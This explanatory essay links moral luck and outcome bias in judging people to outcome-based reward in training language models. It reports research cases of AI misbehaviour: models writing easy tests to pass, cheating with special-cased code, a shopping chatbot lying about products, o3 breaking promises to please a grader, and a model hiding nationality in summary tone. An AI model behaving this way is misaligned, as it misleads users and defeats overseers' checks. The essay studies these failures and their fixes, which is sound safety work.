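It isn't obvious why legislators should give the discount to lucky offenders rather than, say, first-time offenders or people who regret what they did. Sarch raises a similar problem for the suggestion that lighter sentences for attempts are a form of mercy, since mercy could apply whether or not the offender caused harm.

### A lottery for criminals

Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, tries to reconcile unequal sentences with equal guilt. In his example, Dee and Dum both shoot at their enemies with equal malice and effort, but only one succeeds. According to course notes from Pomona College, Lewis first argues that a lottery could be a fair way to punish them, and then that existing law amounts to such a lottery.

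Suppose each shot had a 40% chance of killing, and a court lets both men draw straws. Four straws in ten mean 20 years in prison, and the other six mean five years. Before they draw, both face an average sentence of

$$0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 5 = 11 \text{ years}.$$

Now suppose the law gives 20 years for murder and five for attempted murder. Each man faced the same odds when he fired, but the bullet decided his sentence instead of a straw. If the lottery with straws is fair, it is hard to see why this one isn't.

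An obvious objection is that one man serves 15 years more than the other. Lewis replies that both men faced the same risk. The Pomona College notes compare this with an ordinary lottery, in which people who buy losing tickets can't complain that the result was unfair. But someone who thinks the guilty should suffer in proportion to their guilt may care about the years they actually serve, and the notes describe Lewis himself as undecided.

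Like punishing broken plates, Lewis's lottery has the advantage that the court doesn't need to know how dangerous each shot was. A shot with an 80% chance of killing automatically carries an average sentence of 17 years, compared with 11 for a shot with a 40% chance. A would-be killer who knows the law can take this into account before he fires. But each man draws only once, and a man who learned only from his own sentence would think the penalty for shooting at someone was five years, or think it was 20, depending on where his bullet went.

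## What happens when AI systems are trained on judgments of outcomes?

Like the parents of the child with the plates, developers who train a language model can reward a good result or the way the model went about getting it. Results are usually easier to check, and rewarding them works well when they depend mostly on what the model did. But rewarding results can also teach a model to guess, to take risks that haven't gone wrong yet, or to aim at whatever the grader checks.

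### How judgments become a reward

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe three stages in the usual process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good responses.
2. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which is typically a language model that produces a score instead of text.
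3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model usually takes the chance that a rater prefers A to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater, and a response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as well as possible. In the third stage, the reward model scores responses that no person has read by generalising from the ones that people compared. Some methods leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

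### Appearance, outcome and policy

In experiments by Liang and colleagues, a shopper asked a chatbot which of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot said that two of them did, although it could see in the product data that none did.

A judge could score how the response looks, and this one looks clear and helpful. A judge could also wait to see what happens. The shopper might buy a television and find that it isn't 8K. Or a judge could score the policy behind the response, which is to claim that products have whatever the shopper wants. That policy is bad even if the shopper buys nothing or the next television really is 8K.

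Ordinary preference raters usually see only the response. They may try to predict its consequences, but they don't find out what happens, so luck in the outcome can't affect their ratings.

Automatic graders of code, mathematics and agent tasks score outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, an answer matches the correct one, or an agent finishes its task. Luck can affect these scores, because a model may guess correctly or make two mistakes that cancel out.

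A grader may also measure the outcome badly. In one task in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The training reward depends on whether the model's program passes tests in a file the model also produces, so the model can score well by making the tests too easy. The paper calls the gap between this reward and the result on proper tests *reward hacking*, a term also used for other ways of scoring well without doing what the developers wanted.

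### Would human raters be swayed by luck?

Raters who read a record of an AI agent's work may see both what the agent did and how the task ended. They could then show outcome bias, which means rating a decision as worse only because it turned out badly.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for this bias by telling people everything relevant that the decision maker had known. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The man recovers in one version and dies in the other.

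Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and similar decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician's thinking an average of 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even so, across all matched pairs, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time.

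Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successful decisions higher on average.

In another experiment, a man chose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off, even though he got $200 in both cases.

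Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation study with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version of the story. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are larger than in the original study, perhaps because participants had no earlier answer to repeat.

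Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it shouldn't, and they too rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones, 1.71 against 0.96. If raters share the majority's view, a developer who wants them to ignore luck may need to convince them that they should, as well as remind them to do it.

Baron and Hershey think people may be applying a generally useful rule too widely, since bad results often come from bad decisions. They suggest that people may learn the rule by seeing others punished for bad luck. This resembles Cushman's explanation of fines for unlucky rolls, but Baron and Hershey's results don't fit the teaching theory very well. In their later experiments, students also rated unlucky decision makers as less competent and were less willing to let them decide on their behalf. Choosing someone to make your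 decisions is a kind of partner choice, and luck should hardly affect that choice if the influence of luck comes from a need to teach.

Neither study involved people who rate AI systems, and direct evidence on outcome bias in those raters seems to be missing. These raters may be less biased than students and online volunteers because they have training and written guidelines. But they work quickly, and they would find it hard to judge a record that ends in a deleted database as if they didn't know the ending.

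### Language models as judges

Developers now often use language models as judges in place of people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among these judges' known biases. A judge with this bias ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct.

Language models can also show hindsight bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes research by Matsuura and colleagues in which knowing the outcome similarly shifted models' judgments of patients' medical histories.

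Nakayashiki tested whether a model's reaction to bad luck can change what it does next. Some AI agents write lessons from their past runs and read them before later ones. In the experiment, an agent chose between two tools for a recurring task, such as sending invoices. In a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, the better one had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki set up the task so that one more failure could not make the better tool the worse choice.

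Each of 11 models read about a run in which the agent had sensibly picked the better tool and the tool had failed by chance, then wrote a lesson from the run. A new session of the same model read the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. The new session had enough evidence to see that the lesson was wrong, but it picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

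In half of the tasks, the log didn't show whether failures were independent, so a failure could reasonably be taken as a sign that the better tool had just broken. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in these tasks. It was only about 4 points when the log identified failures as one-off events, but in those tasks switching tools was clearly a mistake.

When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson from that run didn't make the model noticeably more likely to use it again. Bad luck clearly affected the next choice of six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, but had little or no effect on five others, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

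The experiment didn't involve any training, and each model read only one lesson. It also measured what models do after bad luck rather than how harshly they would score another agent for it. A model that advises itself to abandon a good tool after one failure might well give a low score to another agent that chose the same tool, and researchers could use the same tasks to test this.

### Why luck averages out in some training and not in other training

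Suppose an AI agent has to update a customer database and can choose whether to test the change on a copy first. The update goes wrong 2% of the time with the test and 10% without it, the same rates as for the child's two ways of carrying plates.

If developers reward the agent for the actual result and it tries each policy 10,000 times, about 200 updates will fail with the test and 1,000 without it. The difference in failure rates is about 24 times its standard error. Many individual rewards still depend on luck, but luck has almost no influence on what the agent learns overall.

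RLHF can go wrong here because raters see far fewer episodes. Suppose each rater compares one tested update with one untested update, prefers whichever went well, and picks at random if both had the same result. The probabilities are as follows.

| Result of the two updates | Probability | Rater prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the untested one fails | 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% | Tested |
| Only the tested one fails | 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% | Untested |
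| Both succeed or both fail | 88.4% | Either, at random |

Raters therefore prefer the tested update 9.8% + 44.2% = 54% of the time. With enough comparisons, the reward model would score the tested update slightly higher, by ln(0.54/0.46), or 0.16.

With only 20 comparisons, there is a 28% chance that raters prefer the untested update more often than the tested one. If they prefer it 11 times out of 20, the reward model gives testing a score of ln(9/11), or −0.20, compared with skipping the test. Developers might then train the agent for 100,000 episodes with this reward model. Every episode would favour skipping the test, and none could correct the mistake, because the reward model receives no information about what happens to the database. In the terms of the plates example, variance in the labels has become bias in the reward, so extra episodes only teach the agent the wrong lesson more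 thoroughly.

The raters' preference for testing would take about 620 comparisons to reach two standard errors. A large developer has far more labels than that, but few of them may concern database updates. The reward model can make up for this if it learns from many kinds of tasks that testing is good, because luck then averages out across all those labels. The danger is greatest in unusual situations, where few labels are relevant.

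Baron and Hershey say that people, too, can improve their estimates from outcomes only over a sequence of similar decisions. Someone who knows nothing about a deck of cards can use each draw to estimate how many red cards it contains, but someone who knows the deck is ordinary learns nothing from a single draw.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that a few bad labels matter. The researchers generated preferences from a known "true" reward so that they could check their reward models against it. They then had a language model write several responses and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of responses grew, the true reward sometimes rose and then fell, because the system was picking responses that the reward model scored too highly. This pattern was more pronounced when some labels were wrong and when the reward model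 was trained on fewer labels. The wrong labels were random errors rather than reactions to luck, but a rater who prefers the untested update because it happened to succeed gives the reward model the same kind of misleading example.

### Harm that hasn't happened yet

Training on many episodes removes the effect of luck only if the harm occurs in some of them. Suppose that skipping the test saves effort worth 0.01 each time, but that one untested update in 10,000 destroys the database, a loss of 1,000. The average loss from skipping the test is 0.1, ten times what it saves. But an agent that skips the test 1,000 times during training has a 90% chance of never destroying a database, in which case all its experience favours skipping the test.

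People who review an agent's work only after something has gone wrong have the same problem. As Baron and Hershey point out, governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

Near misses can earn a reward. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong database but doesn't have permission, and then completes its task some other way. Its policy is as dangerous as if the command had worked. A grader that looks only at the finished task gives it full marks, and training makes everything it did slightly more likely, including the attempted deletion. A parent who punishes a child only for breaking plates also ignores near misses, but doesn't reward them.

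Simulated accidents would help, since a developer can let an agent destroy as many mock databases as training requires, but they wouldn't help with accidents that nobody thought to simulate.

### Full marks for a lucky guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that right-or-wrong grading is one reason language models state falsehoods confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

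Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being correct, its average score is

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p.$$

Admitting ignorance always scores 0, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays at random will get about one right and give about 364 false ones. It still scores higher than a model that says "I don't know" every time.

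Unlike the unlucky labels about databases, this problem can't be solved with more episodes. One correct guess in 365 is luck, but guessing also scores better on average than not guessing, so more training reinforces guessing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. Nine of them marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a rubric that might give partial credit. Some of the benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues warn that these graders may mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

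Their case rests on this survey and a mathematical argument. They didn't test whether a model trained with right-or-wrong grading makes up more than one trained with some alternative. They also think the false statements begin before any grading, when a model first learns to predict text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training can reduce such errors, and they acknowledge that RLHF has done so for some common misconceptions. They argue that grading explains why the other errors remain.

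The argument is an objection to one way of scoring outcomes, not to scoring outcomes in general. Giving a false birthday is worse than giving none, but the grader scores them equally. If a wrong answer lost enough points, the model would do better to admit ignorance, even if the grader still judged only the answer. Similarly, when both parents punished the child for the same broken plates, the total punishment no longer matched the harm.

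### An honest answer can teach cheating

A model can also get the right result after reasoning in a way that its developers wouldn't want to encourage. Language models write their responses in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. If $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the piece at position $t$, and $R$ is the reward for the whole response, the policy-gradient rule changes the model in the direction

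$$R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far. The same reward multiplies every term, so a correct answer makes each step before it more likely, whether or not the step helped. Over many responses, training tends to remove habits that make correct answers less likely, but not bad habits that have no effect on the answer.

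In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test. To pass it, the model had to cheat by writing a special case for that input.

The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated 28% of the time.
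2. They kept only honest solutions, checked them with a language model and by hand, and ended up with 146.
3. They removed the instruction to cheat from the requests and trained the model to reproduce the honest solutions, along with the reasoning that came before them.
4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original, although this training included no examples of successful cheating. When the researchers kept the instruction to cheat in the training requests, the same honest solutions made the model cheat less.

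The reasoning seems to explain the difference. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to write a program that finds the smallest of three numbers. The reasoning pointed out that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, and discussed adding a special case, but the model then wrote a correct program. With the instruction to cheat removed, training on such examples teaches the model to reason about getting round the tests even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

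The same examples also made the larger GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less after the training, though still more than after ordinary training on the same solutions. For a model that already considers cheating, learning to reject it may matter more.

Azarbal and colleagues don't think this explains why today's leading models cheat. Developers don't normally tell a model to cheat and then hide the instruction, and the researchers tried only one kind of programming task. They also didn't train a model on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. But the experiment shows that a perfectly accurate judge of outcomes can reward the wrong thing, because it gives the same score to a model that never thinks of cheating and one that seriously considers it but doesn't do it.

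### Learning to please the grader

Training on outcomes could also change a model's goals. A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader to tell the two apart.

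In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Each copy then got a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If what the grader rewards doesn't affect the model's behavior, the two copies should break the promise about equally often, or the copy trained on documents saying that the leadership prefers honesty should break it less.

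The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Thinks the grader rewards finishing the task | Thinks the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

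The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version also often wrote in its reasoning that it was making this choice. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 sets of programming tasks, where the documents described style preferences, such as the kind of quotation mark the grader liked. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents described conflicting preferences between users and developers and didn't involve the grader.

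They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, it shifted towards whatever the grader preferred by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These models combine the two kinds of learner that Ho and colleagues described. They treat feedback as information about what the grader wants, but they use that information to get a better score. A parent who tells a child to be careful with the plates hopes that the child will come to care about them, and not just learn what the parent checks.

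The results don't establish that judging outcomes caused the problem. Højmark and colleagues had no comparison model whose grader judged the quality of its decisions, and a model could learn to please that kind of grader too, for instance by writing careful-looking reasoning. The versions of o3 in the experiment also lacked the safety training that developers normally add, although Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably solve the problem. A model that seeks reward can pass the training by behaving well whenever it thinks it is being graded.

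### When seeing the outcome helps

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training on judgments of outcomes worked much better than training on judgments of how a response looked. Their chatbots advised customers who couldn't see the product details themselves. A customer who rates the advice immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and that prediction depends on what the chatbot just said. The chatbot can therefore get a better rating by making the customer too optimistic.

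Liang and colleagues compared two ways of training a chatbot. In one, the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the rater first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the rater and simulated the consequences. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

When the rater scored responses immediately, the chatbot's ratings rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell. The chatbot learned to exaggerate good features and leave out bad ones. When the rater saw the consequences before scoring, ratings and benefit rose together.

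The researchers then had 200 people each shop with help from one of two finished chatbots. A shopper's benefit was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid.

| Average result for shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
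|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. People who rated only the conversation would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

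The improvement also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original model averaged 0.44. After training on shopping conversations, the version with immediate ratings averaged 0.43 and the version with simulated consequences averaged 0.50. The models were fairly small, and people tested the finished chatbots but didn't provide the training ratings, so human raters might not produce the same improvement.

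Luck played almost no role in these shops. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so a disappointed customer was good evidence that the chatbot had misled them. In Baron and Hershey's story, everyone already knew that the operation killed 8% of patients, so one death was no evidence about the physician's judgment. Outcomes are useful to a rater to the extent that they are evidence about the policy, as Holmström's informativeness principle would suggest.

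If the shop sold washing machines, simulated consequences could mislead the rater. Suppose an honest chatbot recommends a machine with a 2% chance of breaking down in its first year, and a dishonest chatbot recommends one with a 10% chance. A rater who saw one simulated year of each machine and judged only by breakdowns would prefer the honest advice just 54% of the time, as with the database updates. A rater who could check the chatbots' claims against the product data would spot the dishonest chatbot without waiting for a breakdown.

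Such a rater would also catch lies that did no damage. In the test with people, shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. If raters had the same information, a chatbot that lied to a customer who then bought nothing would get the same rating as it would without hindsight.

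## How can feedback be aimed at the policy and not the outcome?

Because developers can't read a model's policy directly, they can instead score evidence of it, such as the steps the model took, how sure it was, what an overseer expected from its plan, or how often the same policy causes harm over many runs. They can also keep the same score but change the instructions or comments that go with it, which changes what the model learns from it.

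### Scoring the steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. Asked how many masks he uses in two days, a language model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then gave the right answer, 12. A grader that checks only the answer would reward the nonsensical step along with the rest.

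*Process supervision* means scoring each step instead. If $x$ is the problem, $z_k$ is step $k$ and $r_k$ is that step's own score, the policy-gradient rule changes the model in the direction

$$\sum_k r_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_k \mid x, z_{<k}).$$

A bad step can now have a negative score while the good steps around it have positive ones, even if the answer is right.

Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using primary-school maths problems. One model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate people's solutions step by step. They got the final answer wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The wrong-step figures are rough because they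 come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The models also differed in whose solutions they learned from, so the type of feedback may not explain the whole gap.

The same study found that a reward model can learn to judge steps from outcomes. Uesato and colleagues trained one to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched people's labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The team suspects that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Luck would also tend to average out, since a bad step leads to a wrong answer more often than a right one.

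This may work less well for AI agents. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to judge whether a whole attempt had succeeded, with no feedback on individual steps. They also got better at finding the first mistake, but the gains on agent tasks, between 2.5 and 5.4 percentage points, were smaller and less even than in maths. Agents often fail because of something they didn't do. If an agent updates a database without testing the change first, every step it took may look fine.

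For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels of individual steps in solutions to harder maths problems. Their reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but lowering one of them to 30% reduces the score to 0.25. When the researchers used this model to pick the best of 100 attempts at recent exam questions, it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. This shows that step labels make a better judge of solutions, but the researchers used the scores only to choose between finished solutions, so they didn't test whether step labels also make a better learner.

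In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model with half a billion parameters. They rewarded it for steps that matched a reference solution, for the final answer, or for a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Right answers | Logically valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

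Rewarding steps produced more right answers but less valid reasoning. The model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves, perhaps because each matching calculation earned credit whether or not it fitted the others. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have fixed this, although the figures for validity come from only 45 problems. Giving 10% of the reward for steps and 90% for the answer did worse than rewarding the answer alone, at 49.3%, so adding feedback on steps doesn't always help.

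In theory, a learner may not need feedback on steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows as some power of the number of steps. That factor could still matter a great deal. If it grew as the square of the number of steps, for example, it would be 400 for a 20-step task.

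Labelling steps also takes a lot of work. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an assistant that checks legal compliance in 12 steps needs 12 labels per case instead of one. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave up on step rewards partly because they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, or to judge whether one was correct.

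### Scoring how sure the model was

A model that guesses birthdays scores better than one that admits ignorance, as long as wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change this by asking the model to state its confidence, $q$, along with its answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

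The squared term is the *Brier score*, which forecasters use to measure how far a stated probability was from what happened. The training method stays the same.

Suppose the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. The table shows its reward for different levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
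| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Bluffing now loses reward on average, and the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. This holds for any guess. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term disappears when the model states its true chance of being correct, leaving $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. The model therefore has no reason to choose a worse answer just because its confidence in that answer would be easier to state accurately.

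Luck still affects each reward, but it has less effect when the model reports low confidence. A correct answer gets a reward $2q$ higher than a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. At 20% confidence, the difference is 0.4, compared with 1 under right-or-wrong grading.

For a random birthday, a confident guess earns an average reward of about −0.99, while a guess with an accurate confidence of 1 in 365 earns 0.000008. Because that is still slightly above zero, this reward teaches a model to report low confidence in its guesses rather than to stop guessing. That is enough if users read the reported confidence.

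Some ways of scoring confidence would reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest attempt. Forecasters also use a logarithmic score, which has no limit on the penalty for being confidently wrong. If Damani and colleagues had used it in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0.

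Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of them so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. Ordinary right-or-wrong training left an average gap of 0.37 between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right. The new reward reduced the gap to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary training).

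The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. A model that is off by 21 percentage points on unfamiliar questions can still mislead people badly. The method also needs someone to check the answers, so it can't help where nobody knows the right answer.

### Approving a plan before it plays out

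Uesato and colleagues pointed out another advantage of judging actions one at a time. An assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction has a reason to change what users want so that they become easier to satisfy. If users rate each action by itself, the assistant gains nothing from making them easier to satisfy later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that come later. In MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an action gets credit only for

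$$r^I + r^A.$$

Here $r^I$ is the action's immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. Like value feedback from a parent, the approval includes a judgment about the future. Because the overseer gives it without seeing what happens, luck in the outcome can't affect it.

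In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough, and the program's score depended on passing them. Suppose the judge gives thorough and easy tests 0.9 each, and the model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones. The total is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones, so ordinary training favours easy tests. MONA trains the choice of tests on the judge's score alone, so both kinds earn 0.9.

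With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, and its programs scored well on them but badly on proper tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA and the same judge, the model scored lower during training but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same tight budget more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When trained with MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

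MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The model in the first experiment could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected result. The agent also can't easily learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it.

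For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They intended it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate well. They think it would be safer for such systems than showing overseers simulated consequences, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping chatbots.

### Running the same policy many times

If developers can copy the situation an agent is in, they can measure how often a decision leads to failure instead of relying on a prediction. Suppose an agent decides to update a database without running a test first. Developers could save the state at that point, let the agent continue from it 100 times on copies of the database, and count the failures. They could then do the same for a decision to run the test. At the rates used earlier, about 10 updates would fail without the test and two with it.

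Skipping the test would then score about −0.10 and running it about −0.02, whatever happened to the real database. These are the penalties that remove luck in the plates example, except that the developers have measured the failure rates, while the child's parents had to know them. The gap of 0.08 is 2.4 times its standard error, so one set of runs is usually enough to tell which decision is better. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* supports this scoring by proving that, when developers can run continuations like these, each step's advantage over what the policy would usually do can serve as an ideal step reward.

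Repeated runs don't help much with very rare harm unless developers also count near misses. Suppose one untested update in 100 sends a destructive command to the wrong database, but permissions block 99 of every 100 such commands. One update in 10,000 then destroys a database. A thousand runs will probably include no destroyed database but about ten destructive commands.

They could therefore charge the agent 10 for every destructive command, blocked or not, and nothing extra when one gets through. The average penalty per update is

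$$\frac{1}{100} \times 10 = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = 0.1,$$

the same as if they charged only for destroyed databases, but its variance is about 100 times smaller. To set the charge correctly, they have to know how often permissions fail. If permissions really block only nine commands in ten, the right charge is 100, and an agent that pays 10 will take too many risks.

There seem to be no direct tests of this kind of risk scoring on language models, but Farquhar and colleagues tried something close. In the loan experiment, they replaced the overseer's approval with the result of passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which decided on the loan. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy detected it and made more profitable decisions.

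Their result suggests that developers should be careful about what they measure. Repeated runs remove luck from the score, but if the score rewards something bad, more runs only measure it more precisely. The danger should be smaller when the score measures a harm that is easy to recognise, such as a destroyed database, than when it measures success in general. Even then, an agent might learn to behave carefully only in the copies.

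### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

The other approach keeps the score the same but changes what it means. Suppose a father asks his daughter to cheat at cards so that he can practise catching her, and praises her when she gets away with it. She may get good at cheating in this game without concluding that he wants her to cheat at school. If he praised her for cheating when he hadn't asked her to, she might well draw that conclusion.

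*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. The researchers trained a model on programs that cheated by returning the one result a test expected. During training, they added a request for code that works only on the given test. When tested without the request, the model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained on the same examples without it. The method also worked against flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

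The size of the update may explain part of this. For a choice between two options, training pushes a model towards a response in proportion to 1 minus the response's current probability. If a model cheats 5% of the time without being told to, an example of cheating pushes it by 0.95. If it already cheats 90% of the time when the instructions ask for it, the push is only 0.10, so less can carry over to other situations. Wichers and colleagues did find that instructions usually worked better if they produced more cheating before training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one of their models never cheated in response to the instructions before training, and the method still worked.

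The exact wording of an instruction can matter a lot. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better for reducing flattery than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

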